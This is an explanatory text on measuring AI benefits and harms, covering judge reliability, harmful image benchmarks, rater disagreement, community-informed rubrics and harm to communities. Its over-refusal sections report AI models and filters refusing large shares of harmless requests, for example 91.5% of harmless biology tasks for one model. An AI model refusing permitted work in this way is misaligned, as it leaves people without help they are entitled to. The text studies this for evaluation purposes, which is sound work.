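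Automated judges can also miss harm when a request states its purpose openly. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares automated judges with human labels on two old models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. People judged 4.2% of Llama-2's responses and 5.0% of Llama-3's harmful, a difference well within chance. One widely used classifier put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, which made Llama-3 look safer. The classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 harmful responses, and 14 of those 16 answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews.

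A second judge, OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged 3.5% of Llama-2's responses and 7.7% of Llama-3's, which made Llama-2 look safer. But people considered 34 of the flagged Llama-3 responses harmless, and nearly all of those were refusals. The dangerous topics mentioned in the refusals may have triggered the flags.

### When better quality means more harm

The same skill that makes an output more useful when a request is honest makes it more dangerous when the request is harmful. For example, a fluent fake review with convincing details fools more people than a clumsy one. An evaluator who awards points for fluency in both cases therefore gives higher scores to more dangerous responses to harmful requests.

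*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 image generators with 669 requests for images that would serve a harmful purpose, such as fabricated evidence or posters with dangerous medical advice. Such images can be harmful without looking violent or obscene. Three model judges scored each image from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the request, how fully it realized the intended harm, and how usable it would be for that purpose. The table shows results for four of the generators.

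| Image generator | Refusal rate | Match with the request | Harm realized | Harmful usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.38% | 4.64 | 4.93 | 4.20 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.54% | 4.62 | 4.84 | 4.06 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.54% | 4.09 | 4.37 | 3.73 |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.45% | 3.73 | 3.68 | 3.46 |

GPT Image 2 refused the most requests of the 11 generators, so it would rank as the safest by refusal rate, but the images it produced scored highest for harm. Wan 2.7 Image refused the fewest requests, and its images were the least usable.

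If a usability score of 1 counts as no harm and each further point adds the same amount of harm, a rough estimate of the average harm per request is $(1-r)(u-1)$, where $r$ is the refusal rate and $u$ is the usability score. This gives 3.03 for GPT Image 2 and 2.45 for Wan 2.7 Image. GPT Image 2 would have to refuse about 23% of the requests to bring its average down to Wan's.

Across the 11 generators, scores for matching the request correlated at 0.96 with harm realized and 0.95 with harmful usability. These correlations are partly built in, because an image that closely follows a harmful request will nearly always realize the harm, and because the same judges gave all the scores. Individual images provide stronger evidence. After Zhu and colleagues controlled for differences between generators and between requests, images with better text and data still tended to realize the harm more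 fully (a correlation of 0.44).

In a check on 300 images, the automated scores correlated closely with people's ratings (0.89 to 0.94). But nobody used the images to deceive or injure anyone, so the usability scores are predictions about harm. Zhu and colleagues also warn that their requests don't reflect how often real users ask for such things. FVH-Bench therefore measures something like severity, and estimating likelihood requires other data.

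The study also tested whether safety software could recognize the images. Dedicated detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of 500 harmful images. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% when it applied a general safety policy and 90.8% when it checked separately for relevant content, real harm and visual support for that harm. It raised no false alarms on 200 harmless images in either case. The more explicit definition of harm evidently helped a lot, since the model was the same.

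### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal makes a chatbot less useful and can also do harm, for instance if a patient gives up on the chatbot and asks a less careful one.

Recent models rarely refuse ordinary requests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 100,000 English requests from WildChat. The Beam model refused 2.3% of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of the requests may have been harmful, so the share of mistaken refusals is probably lower.

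Models can refuse harmless requests much more often in specialized work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models biology research tasks in matched sets of three. The tasks in each set differed only in whether the subject was harmless, borderline or potentially dangerous. Refusal rates for the harmless tasks ranged from 0% to 91.5%.

Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model tells the versions apart by subtracting its refusal rate on harmless requests from its refusal rate on potentially dangerous ones. A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both score zero. However, the potentially dangerous requests had a legitimate research purpose, so it's debatable whether a model should refuse them. The last column below repeats the subtraction with a separate set of 15 requests that had a clearly harmful aim.

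| Model | Refused harmless | Refused potentially dangerous | Refused clearly harmful | Score with potentially dangerous | Score with clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 4 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 23 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 30 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 67 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 13 | 92 |
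| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 79 | 97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0 | 1 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate overall but refused the different versions at nearly the same rate. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6, and both refused every dangerous one. Grok 4.20 did best on both scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks too permissive on the first score and excellent on the second, so its rating depends on whether a chatbot should help a legitimate researcher with a dangerous subject, which refusal rates can't settle.

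These results date from May 2026, and newer models may behave differently. They also describe whole products, so a refusal can come from the model itself or from a separate filter that blocks the request. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two for Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. The filter blocked 17.4% of them and the model refused another 6.2%.

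Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Both findings could be true if the company tested with requests that looked less suspicious, or tested without the filter. Users whose harmless questions go unanswered probably don't care whether the model or the filter blocked them.

Developers sometimes choose to accept over-refusal. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The company said it had tuned them conservatively and they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions. It later retrained the biology filter to block many fewer harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. This is consistent with treating risk as likelihood times severity. If a more capable model can do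 more damage when a safeguard fails, the developer has a reason to accept more false alarms.

The evidence on whether safer models must refuse more harmless requests seems to conflict, but the studies measured safety differently. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 between how often models refuse harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 older models between how often they refuse harmless requests and how often they give harmful answers. A model can avoid giving a harmful answer without refusing, for example by explaining why a stereotype is false.

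Some of the tested models did well at both answering harmless requests and avoiding harmful answers, while others did badly at both. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of toxic ones. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of toxic ones. Developers can therefore reduce harmful answers without making a model refuse everything that sounds risky.

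### Removing the harm and keeping the answer

A system can rewrite a harmful answer instead of refusing. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) examined how 57 employees of one multinational company judged such rewrites. The rewrites came from a small model that takes an answer and a type of risk, such as social bias or violent content, and produces a safer version.

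Participants first rated edited answers without seeing the originals. They then saw both versions side by side, rated the edited one and chose between them. The researchers also collected 1,083 written comments and interviewed 17 participants. Overall, people chose the edited version 66.8% of the time, but the figure depended on what they were judging.

| Criterion | Chose the edited version |
|---|---|
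| Fairness | 88% |
| Removal of harm | 66% |
| Relevance to the request | 63% |
| Keeping the original meaning | 51% |

The last figure is no different from chance. Results also varied by topic. In the examples about removing harm, 98% of choices were for the edited answer on moral values, but only 9% were on patriotism. Each criterion had only three examples, so one badly edited answer could change a percentage a lot.

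Participants' comments help explain their choices: they disliked edits that avoided the question. When someone asked whether Harvard or Stanford was more prestigious, the edited answer was safe but didn't compare them, and some participants preferred the flawed original. One said, "If it isn't relevant, fairness doesn't help." Many wanted the system to change only the harmful words. They also marked answers down for grammar mistakes, which have nothing to do with safety.

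People rated the edited answers lower after seeing the originals, so a test that shows only the edited version may not reveal what the editing removed. Nobody in the study saw the originals first, and that order might give a different result.

The participants mostly judged mild harms, such as a condescending remark about how a writer dresses. Their willingness to accept some unfairness for a more relevant answer doesn't carry over to instructions that could kill someone. They were also bystanders, and the people an answer insults might choose differently.

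### A term in the score or a condition

An evaluator can subtract risk from usefulness to get one score, $Q = H - \lambda R$, where $H$ is usefulness, $R$ is risk and $\lambda$ is the weight on safety. Alternatively, the evaluator can reject any model whose risk is above a limit and then compare the rest on usefulness alone.

Suppose model A scores 90 for usefulness and causes 20 serious harms per million conversations, while model B scores 80 and causes 2. If we subtract $\lambda$ points for each serious harm per million, A leads 80 to 79 when $\lambda = 0.5$, but B leads 78 to 70 when $\lambda = 1$. A limit of 5 serious harms per million would rule out A regardless of its usefulness.

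The main problem with subtraction is that a gain for some people can cancel an injury to others. With $\lambda = 0.5$, A could cause ten more serious harms per million and offset them by becoming 5 points more useful. The people harmed may never have used A. Subtraction also lets a developer offset risk with the same abilities that make harmful answers worse.

Setting a limit on harms also has problems. If the limit is 5 harms per million, a model with 4.9 passes and one with 5.1 fails, though no test could reliably tell them apart. A model far below the limit scores no better than one just under it. A model that refuses everything also passes, so the evaluator needs a second limit, on over-refusal.

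Proving that a model meets the limit is also hard. Under the $3/n$ rule, an evaluator would need to test 600,000 random conversations and find no serious harm to show that the rate is below 5 per million. An evaluator who knows how often people make dangerous requests can run fewer tests. If those requests make up 0.05% of use and cause all the serious harm, the model meets the limit by failing on fewer than 1% of them, which 300 tests without a failure would be enough to show. This works only if the test requests resemble the real ones and the evaluator hasn't overlooked another source of harm.

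Setting a limit on harm makes most sense when the harm is severe or irreversible, while subtracting harm from an overall score is reasonable when it is minor, such as a tactless remark. Participants in Candello and colleagues' study traded off minor harms of this kind, and few people would object to those trade-offs. Evaluators can also set minimum thresholds for other qualities, such as accuracy.

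Whichever rule they choose, evaluators should also report how much the safeguards reduce performance. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5. One included a weaker model's answers to the requests that the safeguards had diverted to it, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. Artificial Analysis published only blended scores, in which the weaker model had answered about 8% of the tasks. A buyer can compare the two sets to see how much the safeguards matter for a given kind of work, but can't do this with a single blended score.

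A limit on severe harm would not cover the restaurant owner's request for a fake review, because one fake review leads each reader to a bad dinner at most. But if thousands of owners make the same request, honest restaurants lose customers and people can no longer rely on the review site.

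## Measuring harm to communities

Usually only the person who requested an output can give it a thumbs up or down. A restaurant owner who asks a chatbot for a fake review is probably happy with it, but the readers and other restaurants it harms aren't asked to rate it. Evaluators who want to know how an output affects anyone besides the requester have to find those people themselves.

The people harmed by an AI output may belong to a group that it depicts, or to a community that has to deal with it after someone posts or submits it. Outputs can also affect a shared culture if millions of people publish texts and images that resemble one another. Researchers have documented many harms to vulnerable groups, but Yu and colleagues found that designers of safety benchmarks rarely draw on that work.

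### Groups depicted in outputs

Representational harm is harm done by depicting a social group in a way that demeans, stereotypes or erases it. An output can do this without being insulting. For example, if someone asks for a picture of a guide cane and gets an ordinary wooden walking stick, the image replaces a blind person's tool with one used mostly by sighted people. A user who has never seen a guide cane might still give the picture the highest rating.

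Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, asked three communities what makes such a picture acceptable. They held hour-long online workshops with 10 blind or low-vision people in the UK, 9 people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and 8 from neighbouring Kerala. Members of the research team who belonged to each community chose two objects for it:

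- a guide cane and a braille notetaker (an electronic device for reading and writing braille) for the blind and low-vision group
- the Pallanguzhi, a board game, and the Mridangam, a drum, for Tamil Nadu
- the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat, for Kerala

Participants first looked at 10 to 16 pictures of each object, some made by AI and some real photographs. Facilitators described the pictures to people who couldn't see them. For each picture, participants said whether it could represent the object to the general public, and why. They then listed the features that mattered most.

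The researchers turned these answers into a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each object. In the four-level framework, this is the step from a background concept to a systematized one. The guide cane has seven criteria. It must be a long stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom, and it must not be deformed, have a curved handle, look like a wooden walking stick or have candy-cane stripes.

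An image counts as appropriate only if it meets every criterion. If $c_k(x)$ is 1 when image $x$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$A(x) = c_1(x) \times c_2(x) \times \dots \times c_K(x)$$

Requiring an image to meet all seven criteria is strict. An image generator that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently, would produce an appropriate image only 48% of the time ($0.9^7$).

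People in all three communities wanted the object to look as if it would work and didn't want viewers to confuse it with something else. As one participant put it, "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree".

The rubric results matched most participants' judgements for over 80% of the workshop images. This is weak evidence that the rubrics are valid, because the researchers built them from those same judgements. Participants also disagreed with one another on a third of the images.

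#### What a model leaves out of a rubric

For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write rubrics. It did well on the saree, including the gold border. But its rubric for the braille notetaker required "a display for visual feedback", which is no use to a blind person, and its rubric for the drum left out the black circular membrane that gives the instrument its tone.

A better-informed model could correct these mistakes, but it couldn't make every choice that the participants made. Real braille notetakers have either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, so a picture of either is accurate. Blind participants preferred to show the braille keyboard because it draws attention to touch and supports their case for public spending on accessible technology. Factual knowledge can't settle how a group wants the public to see it, which is for the group to decide.

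#### Where the model judge failed

The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o could apply the communities' rubrics. Five image generators produced 50 pictures of each object, and a member of the research team checked every picture by hand. The last column shows how often a judge that rejected every picture would have agreed with the human.

| Object | Approved by the human | Approved by the model judge | Agreement | Agreement if the judge rejected everything |
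|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o agreed with the human on around 80% of the pictures, but most of the pictures were bad, so a judge that rejected every picture would also score well. GPT-4o did better than that only for the guide cane. The human had rejected about three-quarters of the notetaker pictures that GPT-4o approved, and all of the boat pictures it approved. A developer who relied on this judge would conclude that image generators sometimes draw the boat correctly, when none of the 50 pictures passed.

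The judge assessed obvious features well but shapes and materials poorly. It agreed with the human 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether braille dots formed a valid pattern and 43% on the shape of the boat's stern. Many of the criteria it got wrong were especially important to participants. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may be more accurate, but a developer can find out only by having people check a sample of the judge's answers for each criterion.

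### Harm in ordinary answers

A chatbot can also harm members of a group when they use it themselves. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) studied this for disabled people. They began with five online workshops, in which more than 100 disabled people described how AI systems had failed them. The researchers and disabled contributors used these accounts and their own testing to draw up twelve categories of harm, including stereotyping, pity, dangerous advice and text that overloads people who have trouble processing it. The disabled contributors could veto any category they didn't recognize as a real harm.

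The team wrote 81 ordinary questions and 94 prompts meant to provoke a bad answer. Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4 each answered all 175. Four annotators with experience of disability divided up the 525 responses so that two of them judged each one.

Even the ordinary questions led to harmful answers 13.9% of the time. One answer told a blind person to check whether an egg was done by touching the hot pan. Another gave a thorough list of what could go wrong outside to a person who felt unsafe leaving the house. The person had asked for the list, but it was likely to make their fear worse.

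Neither answer contains an insult, so software that looks for insults won't catch the harm. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1% of the responses that annotators had called harmful, and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2%. These tools were designed for other problems, but a company that relied on them alone would miss nearly all of these harmful responses.

The two annotators disagreed about 143 of the responses (27%), so the overall harm rate depends heavily on how evaluators handle these disagreements. The first and last rows below are calculated from the published counts.

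| Rule for disputed responses | Share of responses counted as harmful |
|---|---|
| Harmful only if both annotators say so | 12.8% |
| Leave disputed responses out | 17.5% |
| A fifth rater decides | 23.6% |
| Harmful if either annotator says so | 40.0% |

The fifth rater was an expert in testing AI systems but had no personal experience of disability. According to Kim and colleagues, this person flagged fewer of the subtle harms than annotators whose disability matched the case. The 23.6% figure covers all the responses, so it depends partly on this rater's judgement.

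Annotators disagreed most about pity and erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters), and agreed more about physical danger. Severity is also hard to put on one scale. For example, dangerous cooking advice may have no legal consequences, and an argument against letting blind people vote causes no physical injury. The researchers therefore rated urgency, legal consequences and harm to the person separately.

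All three authors work for Microsoft, whose Phi-4 had the lowest harm rate (16.0%, compared with 22.9% for Grok-3 and 32.0% for Llama 4 Maverick). The annotators didn't know which model had written each response, so bias is less of a concern. The test is small, with only 10 to 32 prompts per category, so the ranking of models matters less than the kinds of failure it found.

#### The same answer or the same benefit?

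One way to test for unfairness is to change a detail about the user and see whether the answer changes. This can give the wrong result, because a blind cook needs different instructions from a sighted one. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, propose comparing benefits and harms instead. They distinguish morally arbitrary factors $s$, which shouldn't affect how well someone fares, from morally decisive factors $d$, which may. If $F(b \mid s,d)$ is the distribution of benefit or harm $b$, a fair system satisfies

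$$F(b \mid s,d) = F(b \mid s',d)$$

for any two values $s$ and $s'$ of the arbitrary factors. Suppose two people with the same interests and qualifications ask for career advice and one of them mentions being Deaf. Both should get equally useful advice. If the Deaf person gets only a list of jobs that Deaf people are able to do, the system fails. In the egg example, equal benefit requires different text.

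Truong and colleagues leave evaluators to decide which factors count as arbitrary in the formula and what counts as a benefit. They want evaluators to state these choices so that experts and affected communities can dispute them.

### Harms that don't appear in any output

Some harms come from how a company runs its system. For *Queering the Audits*, Pranav and colleagues (2026), who are organizers of QueerInAI, asked 16 queer people at an AI conference to examine four types of system: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a chatbot funded by personalized advertising, software that removes sexual images, and the labelling work behind such software. Groups of four spent 30 minutes looking for harms in what the system produces, the behaviour it encourages, the contact between people it creates or cuts off, and the terms it imposes on them.

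Participants worried that the advertising chatbot could use what someone said about coming out to target them with ads, including ads for "conversion therapy". They asked whose norms would be used to define sexually explicit images, since a definition that reflects the biases of a few decision-makers could lead to the removal of drag performers' pictures. They also pointed out that queer workers may have to read homophobic abuse all day to label it. Scoring the chatbot's answers against a rubric would not detect any of these problems. One group also noted that a flawed chatbot may be better than nothing for a young person with no safe access to a therapist.

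The audit produced a list of possible harms but no measurements of how common they are. Participants discussed types of system rather than testing actual products, and the worksheet may have steered the groups towards similar findings. The organizers also had no ordinary technical audit for comparison, so they can't show that their method finds harms that others miss. The method is mainly useful at the start of an evaluation, when someone has to decide what to measure.

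### What a majority vote erases

Once evaluators have defined a harm, they still need to choose who will rate it. Suppose 100 people rate how harmful a response is from 1 to 5, and 10 of them belong to the group it describes. If those 10 all give it a 5 and the other 90 give it a 1, the average is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4$$

A majority vote would call the response harmless. In both cases, the people it describes have almost no influence on the result.

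Real differences between groups are smaller than this, but they exist. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses on gender-related subjects. Raters gave different scores to the same response in about 85% of cases.

Men rated the responses 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on ranked categories, so they probably describe differences in odds rather than in points on the scale.

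The researchers also used the ratings to train seven small models and tried five ways of handling disagreement. A more negative number means a larger fall in toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each response | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater | −0.146 |
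| Keep only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority vote. Part of this advantage may come from having more training data, but averaging the ratings worked nearly as well, even though it leaves only one rating per response, as a majority vote does. This suggests that the majority vote discarded useful information. If two raters see no problem and a third sees a serious one, the average still reflects the third rating.

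The experiment doesn't show which group's views survived in the trained models, and its toxicity scores came from a model judge (GPT-4o-mini). A difference between groups also doesn't prove that the stricter group is right. The simplest precaution for an evaluator is to report the affected group's scores next to the overall average. This requires recruiting enough members of that group, since a random sample of 100 people may include only one or two.

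### Communities that receive the outputs

Volunteers and editors often have to read text that other people generated with chatbots. This text can waste their time even when it is fluent and pleases the person who generated it.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each person to two submissions a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose at first, reaching 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

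These counts don't measure harm by themselves. Some of the extra papers are surely good, and writing up sound results faster with AI is consistent with the site's purpose. The limit also applies to a careful researcher who has three good papers ready and never uses AI, and no rating of AI-written papers would record the harm to that researcher.

Time spent per useful contribution is a better measure of the burden. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he wrote that about 20% of the security reports sent to the project that year were AI slop, and that only about 5% of all reports had turned out to describe a real vulnerability. Each report took up three or four people, often for half an hour each. If $r$ people spend $t$ hours each on a report and a share $v$ of reports are genuine, the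 time spent per genuine report is

$$B = \frac{r\,t}{v}$$

If 3.5 people each spend half an hour on a report and 5% of reports describe real vulnerabilities, reviewers spend 35 hours for each real vulnerability. About 7 of those hours go to AI slop, which makes up 4 of every 20 reports. Most of the burden came from other bad reports. In January 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for reports to remove the incentive to send in poor ones, which also ended rewards for honest researchers.

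Copy-editors in the study by Shaib and colleagues agreed little on which texts were slop, but curl's developers have an easier task because they can check whether a reported flaw exists. Communities that receive AI outputs are therefore often well placed to measure their quality. They can track how many submissions they accept, how long checking takes, and how many volunteers give up. An AI developer could ask them for these figures, though few communities have time to collect them.

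### When outputs grow alike

A test that scores one output at a time can't detect harm that comes from many similar outputs. If a thousand diners ask a chatbot to write a restaurant review and each gets a charming paragraph about a "hidden gem", every diner may be satisfied, but the review site becomes duller.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured this kind of similarity on 100 real requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They collected 50 responses to each request from each model, and used software to turn every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two responses with embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

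$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Identical responses have a similarity score of 1, and randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

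#### How much of the similarity is surprising?

Two people writing about the same subject will also produce similar texts, so comparing these figures with those for unrelated pairs exaggerates the effect. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, selected pairs of the original responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and the other comparing it to a thief.

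| Pairs of responses | Typical similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | About 0.11 | About 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | 20% to 32% |
| Same request, all pairs | Not reported as a median | 61% |

The last row comes from Jiang and colleagues' test of a setting meant to make responses more varied. Pairs in that test scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The effect is therefore real but much smaller than it appears in the first comparison.

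The critics also counted the ideas directly. *Artificial Hivemind* describes metaphors about time as forming two clusters, one around rivers and one around weavers. In the original responses that Schaeffer and colleagues could examine, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. In a new set from 15 more recent models, 80.5% used a river. They reject the description of two clusters, but their counts still show little variety.

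Neither team knows whether people would do better. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, and a group of human writers might do it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers online but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from AI. A review site may find this easier, since its archive contains reviews written before chatbots were common. An evaluator could compare the most frequent phrases and opinions in those reviews with those in recent ones.

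Changing the prompt helps somewhat. Prompting models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. More importantly, all these tests measure what models produce. People discard some outputs and rewrite others, so establishing an effect on culture would require studying what people publish.

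### Who speaks for a community?

Many researchers who study harm to a group never talk to its members. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 empirical papers on generative AI and Black communities. Only 14 engaged those communities directly, and 3 treated their members as sources of knowledge rather than as subjects of study. In one paper, researchers testing for bias against speakers of African American English wrote test sentences that were exaggerated stereotypes, which a speaker of the dialect could have pointed out.

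The people who take part in a study may not represent the rest of their community. The queer audit recruited people with technical backgrounds at a conference, and DisaBench found its workshop participants through a network of disabled employees. Johnson and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and held every workshop in English, including those for people from Kerala and Tamil Nadu. People without a job, a university education or good English are probably missing from much of this evidence, and they may suffer different harms.

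Members of a group also disagree with each other. Cha (2026) warns in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that consulting a few apparently representative people can turn the views of a group's more powerful members into the standard for everyone in it. Her paper is an argument rather than an experiment, but Ali and colleagues' data support her concern. Agreement about toxicity within each group was low, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Knowing that a rater is a woman or a conservative therefore does fairly little to help predict how they will judge a particular response.

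Johnson and colleagues dropped contested features from their rubrics. For example, blind participants disagreed about whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape, so the rubric doesn't mention tape. This keeps the rubric simple, but the researchers acknowledge that it risks repeating the dominant view. An evaluator could keep the contested feature as a separate item and report how many participants wanted it. That would also help an illustrator who needs a picture for a particular reader.

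### Who does the work?

Careful consultation takes time from people who may already have had to explain themselves often. Participants in Johnson and colleagues' workshops received £75 in the UK and 500 rupees (less than £5) in India. Prices are lower in India, but the difference is smaller than the gap in payment. The researchers also warn that communities may see no improvement in the models after taking part.

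They suggest starting with a model-written rubric and asking community members to check it. If the rubric is nearly right, as with the saree, a short review may be enough. If it contains a mistake like requiring a screen on a device for blind people, the evaluator needs to hold a proper workshop. This would leave more effort for the cases that need it, though people who only correct a draft may not mention wishes that are missing from it.

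A chatbot could instead learn from each user what they find harmful. Cha objects that the people the system serves badly would do most of the work, since they would have to keep correcting it. They might also have to reveal their disability or sexuality to a company to get answers that other users get without asking. Paying a panel of testers costs the company more, but users don't have to give up privacy to be treated better.

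### Harms visible only in aggregate

Consultation works best when people can point to an output that harms them. In the case of fake restaurant reviews, hardly anyone can. Suppose half the restaurants in a town are good. Good ones get five stars in 80% of their reviews, and bad ones get five stars in 40% of their honest reviews. If a share $f$ of the bad restaurants' reviews are fake, and all the fakes give five stars, then the chance that a restaurant with a randomly chosen five-star review is good is

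$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{five stars}) = \frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.4(1-f) + f}$$

| Share of bad restaurants' reviews that are fake | Chance that a five-star review belongs to a good restaurant |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 25% | 59% |
| 50% | 53% |

Without reviews, a reader choosing at random would have a 50% chance of finding a good restaurant. When half of the bad restaurants' reviews are fake, a five-star review is therefore almost useless. This also hurts good restaurants, because their honest reviews no longer set them apart. No single fake review changes these percentages noticeably, so an evaluator who scored each review separately would find almost no harm to the site.

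Measuring the total harm requires combining information from different organizations. The chatbot's developer can estimate how many fake reviews people request, but doesn't see what happens to them. The review site can see a surge of similar reviews and a fall in readers' trust, but can't reliably tell which reviews came from a chatbot, or which company's chatbot wrote them. An evaluator with both sets of records would still need data from before the surge, and a way to separate the effect of AI from that of the fake reviews owners have always written themselves.

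## Combining the measures or reporting them separately

An evaluator who has measured several chatbots' benefit to users, safety and effect on communities has at least three scores for each chatbot, and different chatbots may do best on different measures. A buyer still has to choose one chatbot. The evaluator can combine the scores into one, set minimum thresholds for some of them, or publish them all and leave the choice to the buyer.

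### Three systems, three winners

Suppose a city council wants a chatbot for its residents and has test results for three systems. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. The last column gives the score for the community that each system serves worst.

| System | User benefit | Safety | Worst-served community |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 85 | 85 |

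No system beats another in every column, so the council needs a rule. A common one is a weighted sum of benefit $b$, safety $s$ and community score $c$:

$$S = w_b\,b + w_s\,s + w_c\,c, \qquad w_b + w_s + w_c = 1$$

Another is to reject every system that falls below a minimum threshold and then take the most useful of the rest.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 66.7 | 76.7 | 80.0 | C |
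| Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 83.0 | 79.0 | 73.0 | A |
| At least 75 for safety and 65 for community, then highest benefit | Fails | 80 | 70 | B |

The test results are the same in every row, so the rule alone decides the winner.

The council may not need to agree on exact weights. If it splits the weight left after benefit equally between safety and community, C scores highest when benefit's weight is below 1/2, B when it is between 1/2 and 2/3, and A when it is above 2/3. Two councillors who want benefit weights of 0.2 and 0.4 would both buy C.

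The weights in a combined score determine how much of a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. With weights of 0.8 for benefit, 0.1 for safety and 0.1 for a third measure, one extra point of benefit makes up for eight lost points of safety. A councillor who agrees that "benefit matters most" might not accept that trade-off.

Equal weights aren't neutral either, because their effect depends on how the evaluator marks each test. Suppose a stricter marking scheme gives the three systems 90, 60 and 30 for benefit instead of 90, 80 and 70. Their order on benefit is the same, but with equal weights B now wins with 70.0, and A and C tie on 66.7. Tripling the gaps in one column has the same effect on the ranking as tripling that column's weight. The severity weights in a risk estimate raise the same problem inside the safety column.

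Choosing a threshold also requires judgement. If the council raised the community threshold from 65 to 75, only C would pass. But a threshold rule can reject every system, while a weighted sum always ranks one first, even if all of them are too dangerous to use.

### Publishing the scores separately

The council could also publish the table as it stands. Separate scores keep the trade-offs visible, which is also the reason to report utility as several indicators.

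A profile is sometimes enough to choose between systems without any weights. If a fourth system scored 75, 78 and 65, B would beat it in every column, and the council could drop it whatever its priorities. This happens less often as the number of measures grows. If two systems were equally likely to win on each of ten unrelated measures, there would be only a 0.2% chance that one of them won on all ten. Real measures are often correlated, so clear winners are probably more common than that, but a long profile will usually leave several candidates.

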